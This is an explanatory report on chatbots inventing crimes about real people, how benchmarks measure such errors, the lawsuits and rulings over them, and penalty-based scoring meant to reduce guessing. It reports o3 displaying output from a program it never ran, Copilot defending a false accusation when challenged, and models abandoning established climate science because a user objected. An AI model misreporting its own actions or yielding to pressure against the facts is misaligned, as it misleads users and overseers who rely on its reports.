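When a model defends or gives up a claim, it can look as if it has rechecked the facts. In these experiments, changes that carried no information about the facts were enough to cause either response. Gemma shifted towards the answers of an adviser that was no more accurate than chance, and it held on to an answer more firmly because the answer was labelled as its own. Llama retracted right and wrong answers alike when researchers altered its internal activity. Models also dropped well-established climate science because a user said it was wrong.

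A real check brings in something new, such as a calculation or a source, and the reply depends on the result. Some chatbots can do this when they have a search tool or can run code. But the wording of a reply is poor evidence that they did. For example, o3 displayed output from a program it had never run.

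## How do chatbots come to make false claims about real people?

Some fabrications harm people who took no part in the conversation. Since 2023, chatbots have falsely accused a law professor, a mayor, a court reporter, a US senator and a private citizen from Trondheim of crimes or misconduct. The public record of these cases consists mostly of prompts, answers and company statements. It doesn't show what happened inside the models, so the explanations are inferences, some much better than others.

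It is also unclear how common such answers are. *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, by Magnussen and Böhme, found very few documented cases in three databases of AI incidents and a set of data-protection complaints. That is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because people discover false claims about themselves only if they ask a chatbot or hear from somebody who did.

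### A name with little behind it

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with three sons and no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it described a father convicted of murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and of trying to murder the third. It said the two boys had died in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim in December 2020 and that the father was sentenced to 21 years. None of this happened, but Trondheim is Holmen's home town, he does have three sons, and the age gap ChatGPT gave between the sons was close to the real one, according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025). noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, filed the complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority.

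The most likely reason for the invention is that the model's training data contained almost nothing about Holmen, so it could only continue with whatever usually follows such a question. People mostly ask "Who is X?" about someone in the news, and private citizens rarely get into the news except through a crime or an accident. This would explain why the model produced a crime story, but it is a guess. It also doesn't explain why the model didn't decline to answer, as Claude does by default with unfamiliar names.

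The true details are harder to explain. noyb says that Holmen had asked about his brother in the same chat, but The Decoder reported that noyb published only a screenshot of the accusation, so earlier messages may have supplied the family details. ChatGPT could plausibly have guessed Trondheim, one of Norway's largest cities, but it is less likely to have guessed that he had three sons. The Decoder could not reproduce the murder story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, though by then ChatGPT could search the web.

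Chatbots can also confuse people who share a name. When Neowin repeated Holmen's question for its article *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, ChatGPT mentioned people called Arve Holmen who own businesses in Norway, and acknowledged that they might not be the same person. Without that caution, a model can merge facts about several people into one biography, which Magnussen and Böhme list among the causes of false personal data. Because a name is only a short run of tokens, the model has to use the surrounding text to distinguish people who share it. The evidence for this kind of error comes from general research on ambiguous names, and a namesake doesn't seem to explain any of the five well-known cases.

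Chatbots also invent facts about people whose names are too rare to be confused with anyone else's. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked roughly thirty models for a biography of Martin Monperrus, a software researcher with no known namesakes, and checked the answers from first-hand knowledge. Thirteen models made no errors, while xAI's Grok 4 made nine and OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. The errors included made-up research prizes, university posts and a thesis supervisor.

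None of the errors that Monperrus lists is an accusation. This suggests that models invent details when they have little data about a person, and that the theme of those details comes from the question or from the kind of text in which the name appears. But the test covers one person and one prompt, and an academic with published research has left far more text online than Holmen had. Some models may also have avoided errors by writing less. GPT-5-nano, which made none, gave the shortest answer.

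### The right story and the wrong role

ChatGPT made a false claim about Brian Hood that a lack of text about him can't explain. In 2005 Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, and discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported it, and a court case lasting nearly a decade followed. By 2023 he was a mayor near Melbourne, and constituents began telling him that ChatGPT claimed he had gone to prison for bribery (Fortune, 2023).

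Hood told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that ChatGPT would write five or six paragraphs, some of them entirely correct about names, dates and places, and then add that he had spent 30 months in jail. A reader who checked the first few facts would have had good reason to trust the rest.

Reports of the scandal presumably mention Hood near words such as "bribery" and "guilty", and only a few words in each report make clear who did what. A model that has learned Hood's association with those words better than his role in the scandal may make him the defendant, the most common role in such stories.

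The same confusion probably affected Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had covered trials in Tübingen for decades. In 2024 he entered his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it handled his articles. Copilot described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau who had confessed to abusing children. It also called him an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. All of these descriptions fit defendants in cases Bernklau had reported on, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*.

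According to a German television report, available in translation from alugha, Copilot also described Bernklau as a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker. The two ages suggest that it had attributed details from several defendants' lives to him. When Bernklau asked whether he was really a convicted father, Copilot defended the claim and called it "unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past has a family".

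Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne, attributes the false claims about Bernklau, a court reporter, to training. His name appeared on many articles about crime, so words about crime became the most likely to follow it. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since it predicts that chatbots would make the same mistake about every court reporter. German newspapers often withhold defendants' full names, so the reporter's may be the only full name in an article, which would make the mistake easier. Asking chatbots about a few hundred court reporters in different countries would be a simple test.

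Copilot may instead have made the mistake while searching. It combines a language model with results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and a guest on the television programme suggested that this combination produced the false story. If so, the model would have had several pages in its context, some with Bernklau's name and some with details of crimes, and merged them into one answer.

Two details favour this explanation. Copilot supplied Bernklau's address, telephone number and directions to his home, which look more like the contents of a web page than something learned in training. The accusations also disappeared after a complaint and came back within days, much faster than companies normally retrain a model. Neither detail is proof, and a temporary filter could also explain why the accusations disappeared and came back.

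AI summaries above ordinary search results can go wrong in the same way. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over a false claim in one of them.

### Questions that ask for an accusation

In 2023 Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT for five examples of sexual harassment by professors at American law schools, with quotations from newspaper articles. Three of the five examples it gave appeared to be false, according to a Washington Post report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

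One of the three concerned Jonathan Turley, a prominent law professor. ChatGPT claimed that a former student had accused Turley of sexual comments and attempted touching on a law school trip to Alaska. It cited and quoted a Washington Post article of 21 March 2018, but the newspaper found no such article. ChatGPT also placed Turley at Georgetown University, but he teaches at George Washington University. He has never taken students on a trip to Alaska or anywhere else, and has never faced such an accusation, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?* reports.

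Volokh's request did not name Turley, but it assumed that five documented cases existed. A model that could recall only two had to give fewer than five or invent the other three. Because the request also asked for quotations, inventing a case meant inventing news coverage to quote. Turley's name was a likely choice because it often appears near the words "law professor", and it was probably also familiar enough to weaken any default refusal to answer. Two of the five answers did not appear to be false, which would have made the invented ones more convincing.

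Someone asked Google's Gemma whether Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had been accused of rape. Gemma answered that during Blackburn's 1987 campaign for the state senate, a state trooper had alleged a sexual relationship with her that involved "non-consensual acts". It also supplied links to news articles, but they led to error pages and unrelated stories. Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google that there was no such accusation and no such trooper, and that the campaign took place in 1998.

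A yes-or-no question can supply a name and a crime without asserting that they are connected. A model can answer "no", but an answer that connects the two is a natural continuation. Similarly, Dutta and colleagues found that asking about a Hitler reference in a film often produced a scene containing one. Nobody has published Gemma's answers to a neutral question about Blackburn, which would help show how much the wording mattered.

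In a second letter, Blackburn reported that Google's Gemini did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She argued that the fabrication therefore resulted from Google's choices and was not inherent to the technology. The comparison shows that a model can answer this question safely. However, she reported the result in November 2025, after the story had been in the news, so Gemini may have had new pages to draw on or a new safeguard.

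Blackburn also sees a pattern of bias against conservatives, and points to the activist Robby Starbuck, who sued Google over similar claims. A few examples chosen because the targets were conservative can't establish such a pattern. A proper test would ask chatbots the same questions about matched politicians from both parties.

### How often models get facts about people wrong

The best-known figures come from PersonQA, which checks models' answers about people against publicly available facts. In April 2025, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. In August, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) added results for two open models and a new figure for o4-mini.

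For each model, the shares of right and wrong answers add up to less than 100%. The model presumably declined to answer the remaining questions, so the last two columns can be calculated from the other figures. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Reported | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April 2025 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36 |
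| o4-mini | April 2025 | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57 |
| o4-mini | August 2025 | 36 | 36 | 28 | 50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 30 | 49 | 21 | 62 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 16 | 53 | 31 | 77 |

OpenAI says o3 makes more false claims because it makes more claims overall, both right and wrong. Out of every 100 questions about real people, o3 did answer about 29 more than o1, and it got 12 more right but 17 more wrong. OpenAI attributes o4-mini's errors to its smaller size, since smaller models contain less knowledge.

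The rate for o4-mini fell from 48% to 36% in four months while its accuracy stayed the same, so it evidently declined to answer more often, perhaps because OpenAI tested a later version or used different settings. The August tests gave the models no web access, so they are weak evidence about chatbots that can search. They also covered only models from 2025 or earlier. By October 2025, an OpenAI update on GPT-5 used only SimpleQA, which covers facts of all kinds, to measure hallucination.

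PersonQA is a poor measure of the risk of defamation. It counts a wrong birthplace as much as an invented murder, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the questions concern crimes. Someone like Holmen couldn't appear in the test, because the answers are marked against publicly available facts. Outsiders also can't examine the questions. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* that OpenAI did not appear to have shared further details of the test.

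### Correcting a sentence that nobody stored

What a language model has learned is spread over "huge lists of numbers", as the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge says in *Can a ‘bot’ be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023). The model doesn't store its answers as sentences, so a false claim can't be deleted from it the way a newspaper can delete a sentence from its website. The same numbers also help to produce its other answers, including true ones.

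Developers can train a model further to make a particular falsehood less likely. noyb has asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to do this for Holmen. Researchers are also trying to remove the influence of selected data from trained models, an approach called *machine unlearning*, but Magnussen and Böhme consider the existing methods a starting point at best. Thorne suggests that a permanent fix for Bernklau would mean removing his name from his own articles in the training data. That would protect his reputation, but the data would no longer credit him with his work.

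Checking that a correction has worked is difficult too, because answers vary. If a chatbot gives a false answer with probability $p$ each time, the chance of seeing only clean answers in $n$ attempts is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

If $p$ is 2%, fifty clean answers in a row would still happen about 36% of the time, and it would take about 150 answers to be 95% sure of catching the false one at least once. The accusations against Bernklau, for example, disappeared after a data protection officer contacted Microsoft, but they were back in Copilot's answers about three days later.

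Companies have therefore relied on filters that are triggered by a name, whether or not the statement is true. OpenAI changed the newer version of ChatGPT to describe Hood's role correctly, but made the older one return an error message when users asked about his past. 404 Media later found that ChatGPT failed when asked about Turley and another law professor, apparently because of a filter on their names. Such a filter also affects anyone else with the same name.

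According to Thorne, Microsoft gave Copilot a prepared answer that Bernklau was not guilty. Magnussen and Böhme describe a stricter filter that stopped Copilot from using his name at all. The two accounts may refer to different times. The prepared answer is true, but users may first learn of the accusation from it. A complete block is worse for a journalist, because readers and employers can no longer find his work through Copilot.

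The companies first responded mostly with disclaimers. Hood says OpenAI ignored his lawyers' letter, then replied aggressively and relied on a notice that ChatGPT was not fully accurate. He dropped his planned lawsuit, mainly because of the cost. OpenAI sent Holmen a template reply, and Microsoft referred the television reporters to its terms of use.

Google said it had never meant Gemma for consumers or for factual questions. *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), a TechCrunch article reproduced by Capitol Releases, reports that Google removed the model from AI Studio, its website for developers, but kept it available through an API. Blackburn objected that developers had already built copies of Gemma into hundreds of applications. She is right that this limits what Google can do, since a company can't recall a model that other people have downloaded the way it can update its own chatbot.

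Web search seems to have helped Holmen more than any correction. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT no longer tells the murder story, and that noyb attributes this to its new ability to look people up. OpenAI told the BBC that the complaint concerned a version without search. But the model may still invent a story about him when search is switched off. Ireland's data protection authority has since taken the lead on the complaint, which noyb still listed as pending in late November 2026, twenty months after filing it.

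## When is a company liable for what its chatbot says about a person?

In May 2025, OpenAI won what appears to be the first American lawsuit over a chatbot's false accusation. A year later, courts had begun to side with the people and companies accused. A court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers, and judges in Delaware and Illinois refused to dismiss lawsuits over false statements by Google's AI. None of these 2026 rulings awarded damages, and the American rulings did not decide whether Google had done anything wrong.

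### What a plaintiff has to prove

U.S. defamation law varies by state. A plaintiff must generally show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about them, that someone else received it, that the defendant was at fault and that the statement did harm.

A statement counts as one of fact if a reasonable reader would take it as a claim about something real. "He embezzled money" qualifies, but an obvious joke does not. Lawyers call it *publication* when a statement reaches someone other than its subject, even in an email to one reader. An accusation that only its subject has seen is not published, which is a problem for people who learn of a chatbot's claims by asking about themselves.

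The required degree of fault depends on the plaintiff. A private person usually has to prove *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove *actual malice*, which the Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice has little to do with spite. The evidence of it must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

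Harm can mean lost income, a damaged reputation or emotional distress. Some states presume harm when the accusation is serious enough, a doctrine called *defamation per se*. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) notes that Delaware recognises this doctrine and that Google argues Tennessee does not.

These rules are hard to apply to chatbots, especially the rule on fault. A newspaper story has a reporter and an editor, and a court can ask what they knew. When a chatbot invents a crime, usually nobody at the company has seen the sentence before the user reads it. The model's internal activity may contain some sign of doubt, but The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) points out that the relevant knowledge is the company's, not the AI's. (This is the blog of Eugene Volokh, whose question to ChatGPT produced the false story about Jonathan Turley.) Adams specifies that a plaintiff must eventually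 prove actual malice in the particular people responsible for the publication.

People use chatbots because they expect the answers to be mostly right, and they can't tell from a disclaimer attached to every answer which one is false. This weakens companies' argument that nobody who has read "AI can make mistakes" would take an answer as fact.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters is an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a real lawsuit that did not involve Walters. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Walters of defrauding the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and embezzling its money. Walters sued OpenAI. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the Georgia court first refused to dismiss the case and gave no reasons. After both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie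 Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 without a trial.

OpenAI won on several grounds, and any of the main ones would have been enough.

**The statement had no defamatory meaning.** Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). It had also replied that it could not open his link before it invented the summary. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that Riehl admitted he had not believed the accusation.

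**OpenAI was not negligent.** Walters did not identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and OpenAI had not. Nor did he rebut an expert's testimony about OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. He argued instead that releasing a system known to make mistakes was itself negligent. Cason rejected this because it would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. That would be *strict liability*, and American defamation law requires fault.

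**The court found no actual malice.** It treated Walters as a public figure, at least on gun rights. He pointed to OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT can hallucinate and to its promotion of the product for research. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

**Walters could not recover damages.** He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he could not rely on presumed harm without proving actual malice. He could not recover punitive damages because he had not asked for a correction before suing, as Georgia law requires.

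OpenAI won, and Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented it, says the court adopted all its arguments. But the claim was unusually weak. The accusation had one known reader, who didn't believe it, and OpenAI had received no complaint. A private person would have a much better case on every ground if their employer believed a similar story and the chatbot's maker had ignored a warning about it. The decision also comes from a single trial court, so judges elsewhere are free to disagree.

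### Starbuck against Meta and Google

The activist Robby Starbuck first sued Meta, in April 2025, over a chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The two sides settled that August, and Starbuck went on to advise Meta about bias in AI. No court decided whether Meta was liable, so the settlement does little to clarify the law.

In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google for $15 million. His complaint lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October. They included claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says the tools fabricated all 22 statements and the sources cited for them. Google has not argued that the statements are true.

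Google's spokesperson said the issues mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, its earlier chatbot, "that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. But the 22 statements all date from 2025. Starbuck cites the Bard episode as evidence of what Google already knew and does not seek damages for it.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, and Adams refused on 24 July 2026. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. In Delaware, the case then goes ahead if the plaintiff could *possibly* win, a lower standard than the "plausible" claim that federal courts require. The ruling therefore contains almost no findings about what Google or its AI did.

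Google first argued that Starbuck had not shown publication. He had not named anyone who received the statements, although he said they had reached his children and colleagues. He also said a woman had asked him about assault allegations she had seen in a Google tool, and that someone else had believed its claim about the Capitol. Adams found this enough for now, though Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that the two strangers would probably have to be identified and questioned later. Delaware law, unlike the test Google drew from *Walters*, doesn't require proof that a recipient believed the statement.

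Google also denied actual malice, pointing again to its disclaimers. Adams replied that, unlike the court in *Walters*, she had no evidence of what the warnings said or who had seen them. She also noted that Starbuck said he had warned Google before the 22 statements appeared.

On damages, Google argued that Tennessee law applied and required Starbuck to plead actual harm. Adams found that Starbuck had done so by describing his fear of an attack on his family, since emotional distress counts as actual harm in Tennessee. The claim therefore survived under either state's law.

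### The chatbot as a witness against its maker

Oddly, Starbuck uses the AI's own answers in his case. He says Google's AI admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike.

Under this theory, the answers are evidence about people at Google. If engineers had built the system to damage Starbuck's reputation, they would have acted deliberately, and an accurate description from the system would help prove it. Google objected that the complaint asks the court to believe both that the AI constantly lies about Starbuck and that what it says about itself is true. Adams answered that a chatbot might be wrong about Starbuck but right about its records or design. She called the bias theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before *discovery*, when each side can demand the other's documents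 and question witnesses.

That may be the correct decision under Delaware's rules, but the answers are very poor evidence. A language model normally has no record of other users' conversations in its context and no access to its developers' motives. Models do invent accounts of their own actions, as o3 did, and the exact count of users looks like another invention. A leading question could also have produced the confession, as Google suggests.

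Discovery could settle much of this. If Google keeps suitable logs, they may show how many people received such answers, and internal messages may show whether anyone intended them. The chatbot's statements would then hardly matter. If the logs and messages show neither, the statements alone seem unlikely to amount to clear and convincing evidence.

### Keene and Wolf River

James Keene is an author and, by his own description, a former FBI operative. The television series *Black Bird* dramatises his attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison. He says that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence, and later that it was for murdering three women. If so, the system most likely confused Keene with the suspect, much as ChatGPT wrongly described the whistleblower Brian Hood as a convict.

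In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, let part of Keene's defamation suit against Google proceed. According to Keene's new complaint, the court dismissed the part tied to one exhibit. Google had argued that its Overviews were starting points for research and not statements of fact, because a notice said that AI "may include mistakes". The parties disputed whether the notice had appeared at all, and the judge found that he could not resolve this at that stage. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene must prove actual malice. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a blog report based on the new complaint and the blog's own earlier coverage.

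Keene filed that complaint on 14 October. It alleges that the false claim of a life sentence appeared again in June 2026, and that Overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. He denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin. The complaint gives inconsistent sums of money, $2.5 million on its first page and apparently $250 million later. By mid-October, Google had not filed a response, and no court has found any of the allegations true.

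Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company, says that an AI Overview falsely named it as a defendant in a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. Google moved the case from state to federal court. In July 2025 Wolf River asked to have it sent back to state court, and that request was still pending when Haynes Boone described the case. The request didn't address whether Google was liable. Wolf River may have some advantages over Walters. A business can point to lost contracts as proof of harm, and if the court doesn't treat it as a public figure, negligence may be enough to establish fault.

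### What changes after a complaint

A complaint can give someone at the company the knowledge that was missing in *Walters*. Volokh thinks that continuing to publish false statements after executives and lawyers knew about them might be enough to show actual malice. A complaint would also make negligence easier for a private plaintiff to prove, since a reasonable company might be expected to investigate a specific warning.

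But the content of the complaint matters. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025, shortly before the first of the 22 statements. Neither side gave the letters to the court, so Adams did not know which falsehoods they identified. She allowed that they might have covered all 22 and reached the right people, who then did nothing. At trial, Starbuck will need to prove something close to that. A letter about one invented crime is not obviously notice that Google's AI will later invent a different one.

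Keene's allegations show the difference. He says he complained in May 2025 about the life-sentence claim, and Google apologised privately and blamed an error by its AI. If the claim did reappear a year later, Google could hardly say that nobody there knew it was false. His case on the "kingpin" statement looks weaker, because the report of his complaint mentions no earlier warning to Google about that description.

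A complaint does not prove that the statement is false, because people also deny true accusations. A company that deleted everything its subjects disliked would hide a lot of real misconduct. Still, a chatbot company can often check an accusation more easily than a newspaper with a confidential source can. If the chatbot's answer cites a web page, an employee can open the page and see whether it contains the accusation.

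Liability may also depend on whether the company could have fixed the problem. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how, but Adams found no binding authority that required him to do so at this stage. Even a sincere attempt may fail, because a chatbot's answers vary. If a correction cuts the rate of a false accusation from 2% to 0.1%, and 10,000 people then ask about the person, about ten would still see it, instead of 200. It would be harsh to call that company reckless, but much easier to justify the label for a company that received the same warning and left the rate at 2%. Courts will probably need evidence about what each company tried, which is another reason these cases are hard to decide early.

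### Is there immunity under Section 230?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the person it harms can generally sue the user but not the network. The protection does not cover content the service helped to create. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

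Immunity seems hard to justify for a fabrication. If Starbuck's account is right, no other person wrote that he shot a man, so there is nobody else to sue. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer say that the statute does not protect AI-generated content. None of Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case relied on Section 230. That suggests that immunity may not apply, but a defendant can omit an argument for tactical reasons, and the court did not rule on the point.

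A company's best argument for immunity is that a model only recombines text that other people wrote. This argument is stronger when an AI summary faithfully repeats a false claim from a web page, especially if it quotes the page. It is much weaker when the model combines two true pages into a false accusation, because the damaging part comes from combining them. Who is liable could therefore depend on whether the model fabricated the claim or repeated it.

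*Bouck*, a case about advertising on social media, offers some support for this reading. The judge let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. But Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that this too was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, that it does not bind other courts and that the federal appeals court may never uphold it. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects a company from liability for its chatbot's false statements.

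### The Munich judgment and data protection

The Munich case concerned two related publishing companies. In January 2026 someone searched Google for one of their trading names, Verlagshaus24, and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and often changed its name. It had apparently confused the publishers with other companies, and its first cited source, a law firm's warning, did not mention them.

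The publishers sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied that the email address could not handle complaints and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days after the letter, a new search still produced a similar text. On 28 May 2026, the Munich I Regional Court prohibited Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26).

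German law distinguishes a *direct* from an *indirect* interferer. An ordinary search engine is indirect because it only helps people find other people's pages, and it has to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The court held Google directly responsible for the Overview because the text had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the AI and was the only party that could influence its algorithms.

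Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a publisher is normally liable for a misleading headline even if the article corrects it. The Overview made sense without further reading and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

The court also reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to answer for subtler falsehoods, because the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusation. The judges considered a softer rule that would require Google to check only after a complaint, but they did not need to adopt it because Google had received complaints and still had not compared the Overview with its sources.

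The Munich ruling and *Walters* are less directly opposed than they seem. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, while the Munich court found none in the Overview. The publishers also wanted an order to stop, which does not require fault in German law, so the judges did not have to consider what anyone at Google knew. Walters wanted damages, which did require the company to be at fault.

The German ruling is also only an interim injunction from a court of first instance, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists three other German courts that have moved in a similar direction. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that competition law could make a company liable, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to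 a chatbot's fabrication. In May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm found a parallel duty in unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno concludes that any company offering such a system to the public "now owns what that system says", but this is better read as a prediction until the Federal Court has ruled.

People in the European Union can also rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. This duty is in some ways much broader than defamation law, because a wrong birthday can breach it without harming anyone's reputation, and the person doesn't have to prove malice. But the GDPR protects only human beings, so the Munich court could not use it to protect the publishers.

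It is less clear what "every reasonable step" means for a language model, or whether a filter on a person's name would be enough. The pending complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen could help answer this.

### Who should bear the cost?

The case for liability starts with the company's control over how the model is trained, whether it searches the web and how readily it answers questions about people. The person harmed by a false statement usually can't prevent it and may never hear of it. If the company doesn't have to pay for the harm, it has less reason to spend money on accuracy instead of relying on a general disclaimer, which is cheaper.

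The opposing argument is that these tools answer questions about almost anyone, and no company can check every sentence in advance. Developers facing large claims might extend filters like the one on Turley's name to many more people, which would block true answers too. Lawsuits can also be expensive even for a company that eventually wins. Volokh and Bambauer discuss a possible wave of costly litigation, which is a reasonable worry given Delaware's low threshold for starting discovery. A large company can absorb such costs more easily than a small developer.

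A well-known formula for negligence, from the American judge Learned Hand, helps to show where the two sides disagree. A defendant should take a precaution if

$$B < PL,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it and $L$ is the size of the loss. (The comparison assumes that the precaution would prevent the harm.) For a chatbot, $B$ includes the correct answers that users would lose. Making a model abstain whenever it is unsure can be very costly by this measure, as the simulation by Yona and colleagues showed. Checking one named accusation after a complaint costs far less, and $P$ is higher because the company knows that the model has already made the claim.

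This favours liability for ignoring a specific and credible complaint, and makes strict liability for every error harder to defend. It may also favour a duty to check AI summaries against the pages they cite. The Munich court thought Google could do such checks. Google told the court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges found that it had not explained or supported this claim. More evidence about the cost of such checks could strengthen or weaken the case for requiring them.

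Free speech complicates the choice. The actual malice rule is meant to let people discuss public figures without fearing that every mistake will lead to a ruinous lawsuit. The Munich judges gave free speech less weight for an AI Overview because its negative opinion of the publishers came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. That seems right about the speaker's interest, but readers also have an interest in learning about real misconduct, even when software writes the summary.

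However, a rule based only on complaints doesn't protect people who never learn what a chatbot said about them. Holmen could complain only because he had asked ChatGPT about himself. If a landlord or an employer had asked instead, they might have turned him away without saying why, and he wouldn't have known there was anything to complain about.

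## What reduces fabrication and the defence of false claims?

People can't ask for a correction to a false accusation they never hear about, so it matters whether a model can be prevented from making it. Researchers have tried penalising errors in tests, training models to abstain, checking citations and training models to report their own failings. Most of these remedies also mean that users get fewer correct answers. Users can also protect themselves, although much of the usual advice is untested.

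### Making wrong answers expensive

Ordinary grading rewards guessing because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". The classic remedy is to subtract points for errors. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) gives the rule in its simplest form. An examiner picks a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

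$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold, assuming its confidence is accurate.

With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 60% confident, its expected score from answering is $0.6-0.4\times 3=-0.6$, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence, the expected score is $0.9-0.1\times 3=0.6$, so it should answer. Setting $t=0$ gives ordinary accuracy, and $t=0.5$ gives the net score used in AA-Omniscience.

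In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. The instructions might offer 75% credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. They propose this because the harm of an error depends on the situation. An invented acronym is usually harmless, but an invented capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous. If the penalty is hidden, a model's score depends partly on whether its level of caution happens to match what the examiner wants, so a model that can answer fewer questions correctly can still score higher.

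They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four had negative scores and would have done better by abstaining on every question. Having a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed had lowered every model's accuracy, but with the penalty stated at $t=0.5$, it raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. The paper also reports a gain at $t=0$, but this is weaker evidence that caution helps, because the researchers switched to a method that picks the better of two answers and never abstains.

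Smaller models seem to respond to the wording of the rule but not to the number in it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. An extra line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the stricter threshold. One version made contradictory decisions on 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. A benchmark that reported only abstention rates would have missed these problems.

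### Who has adopted such rules?

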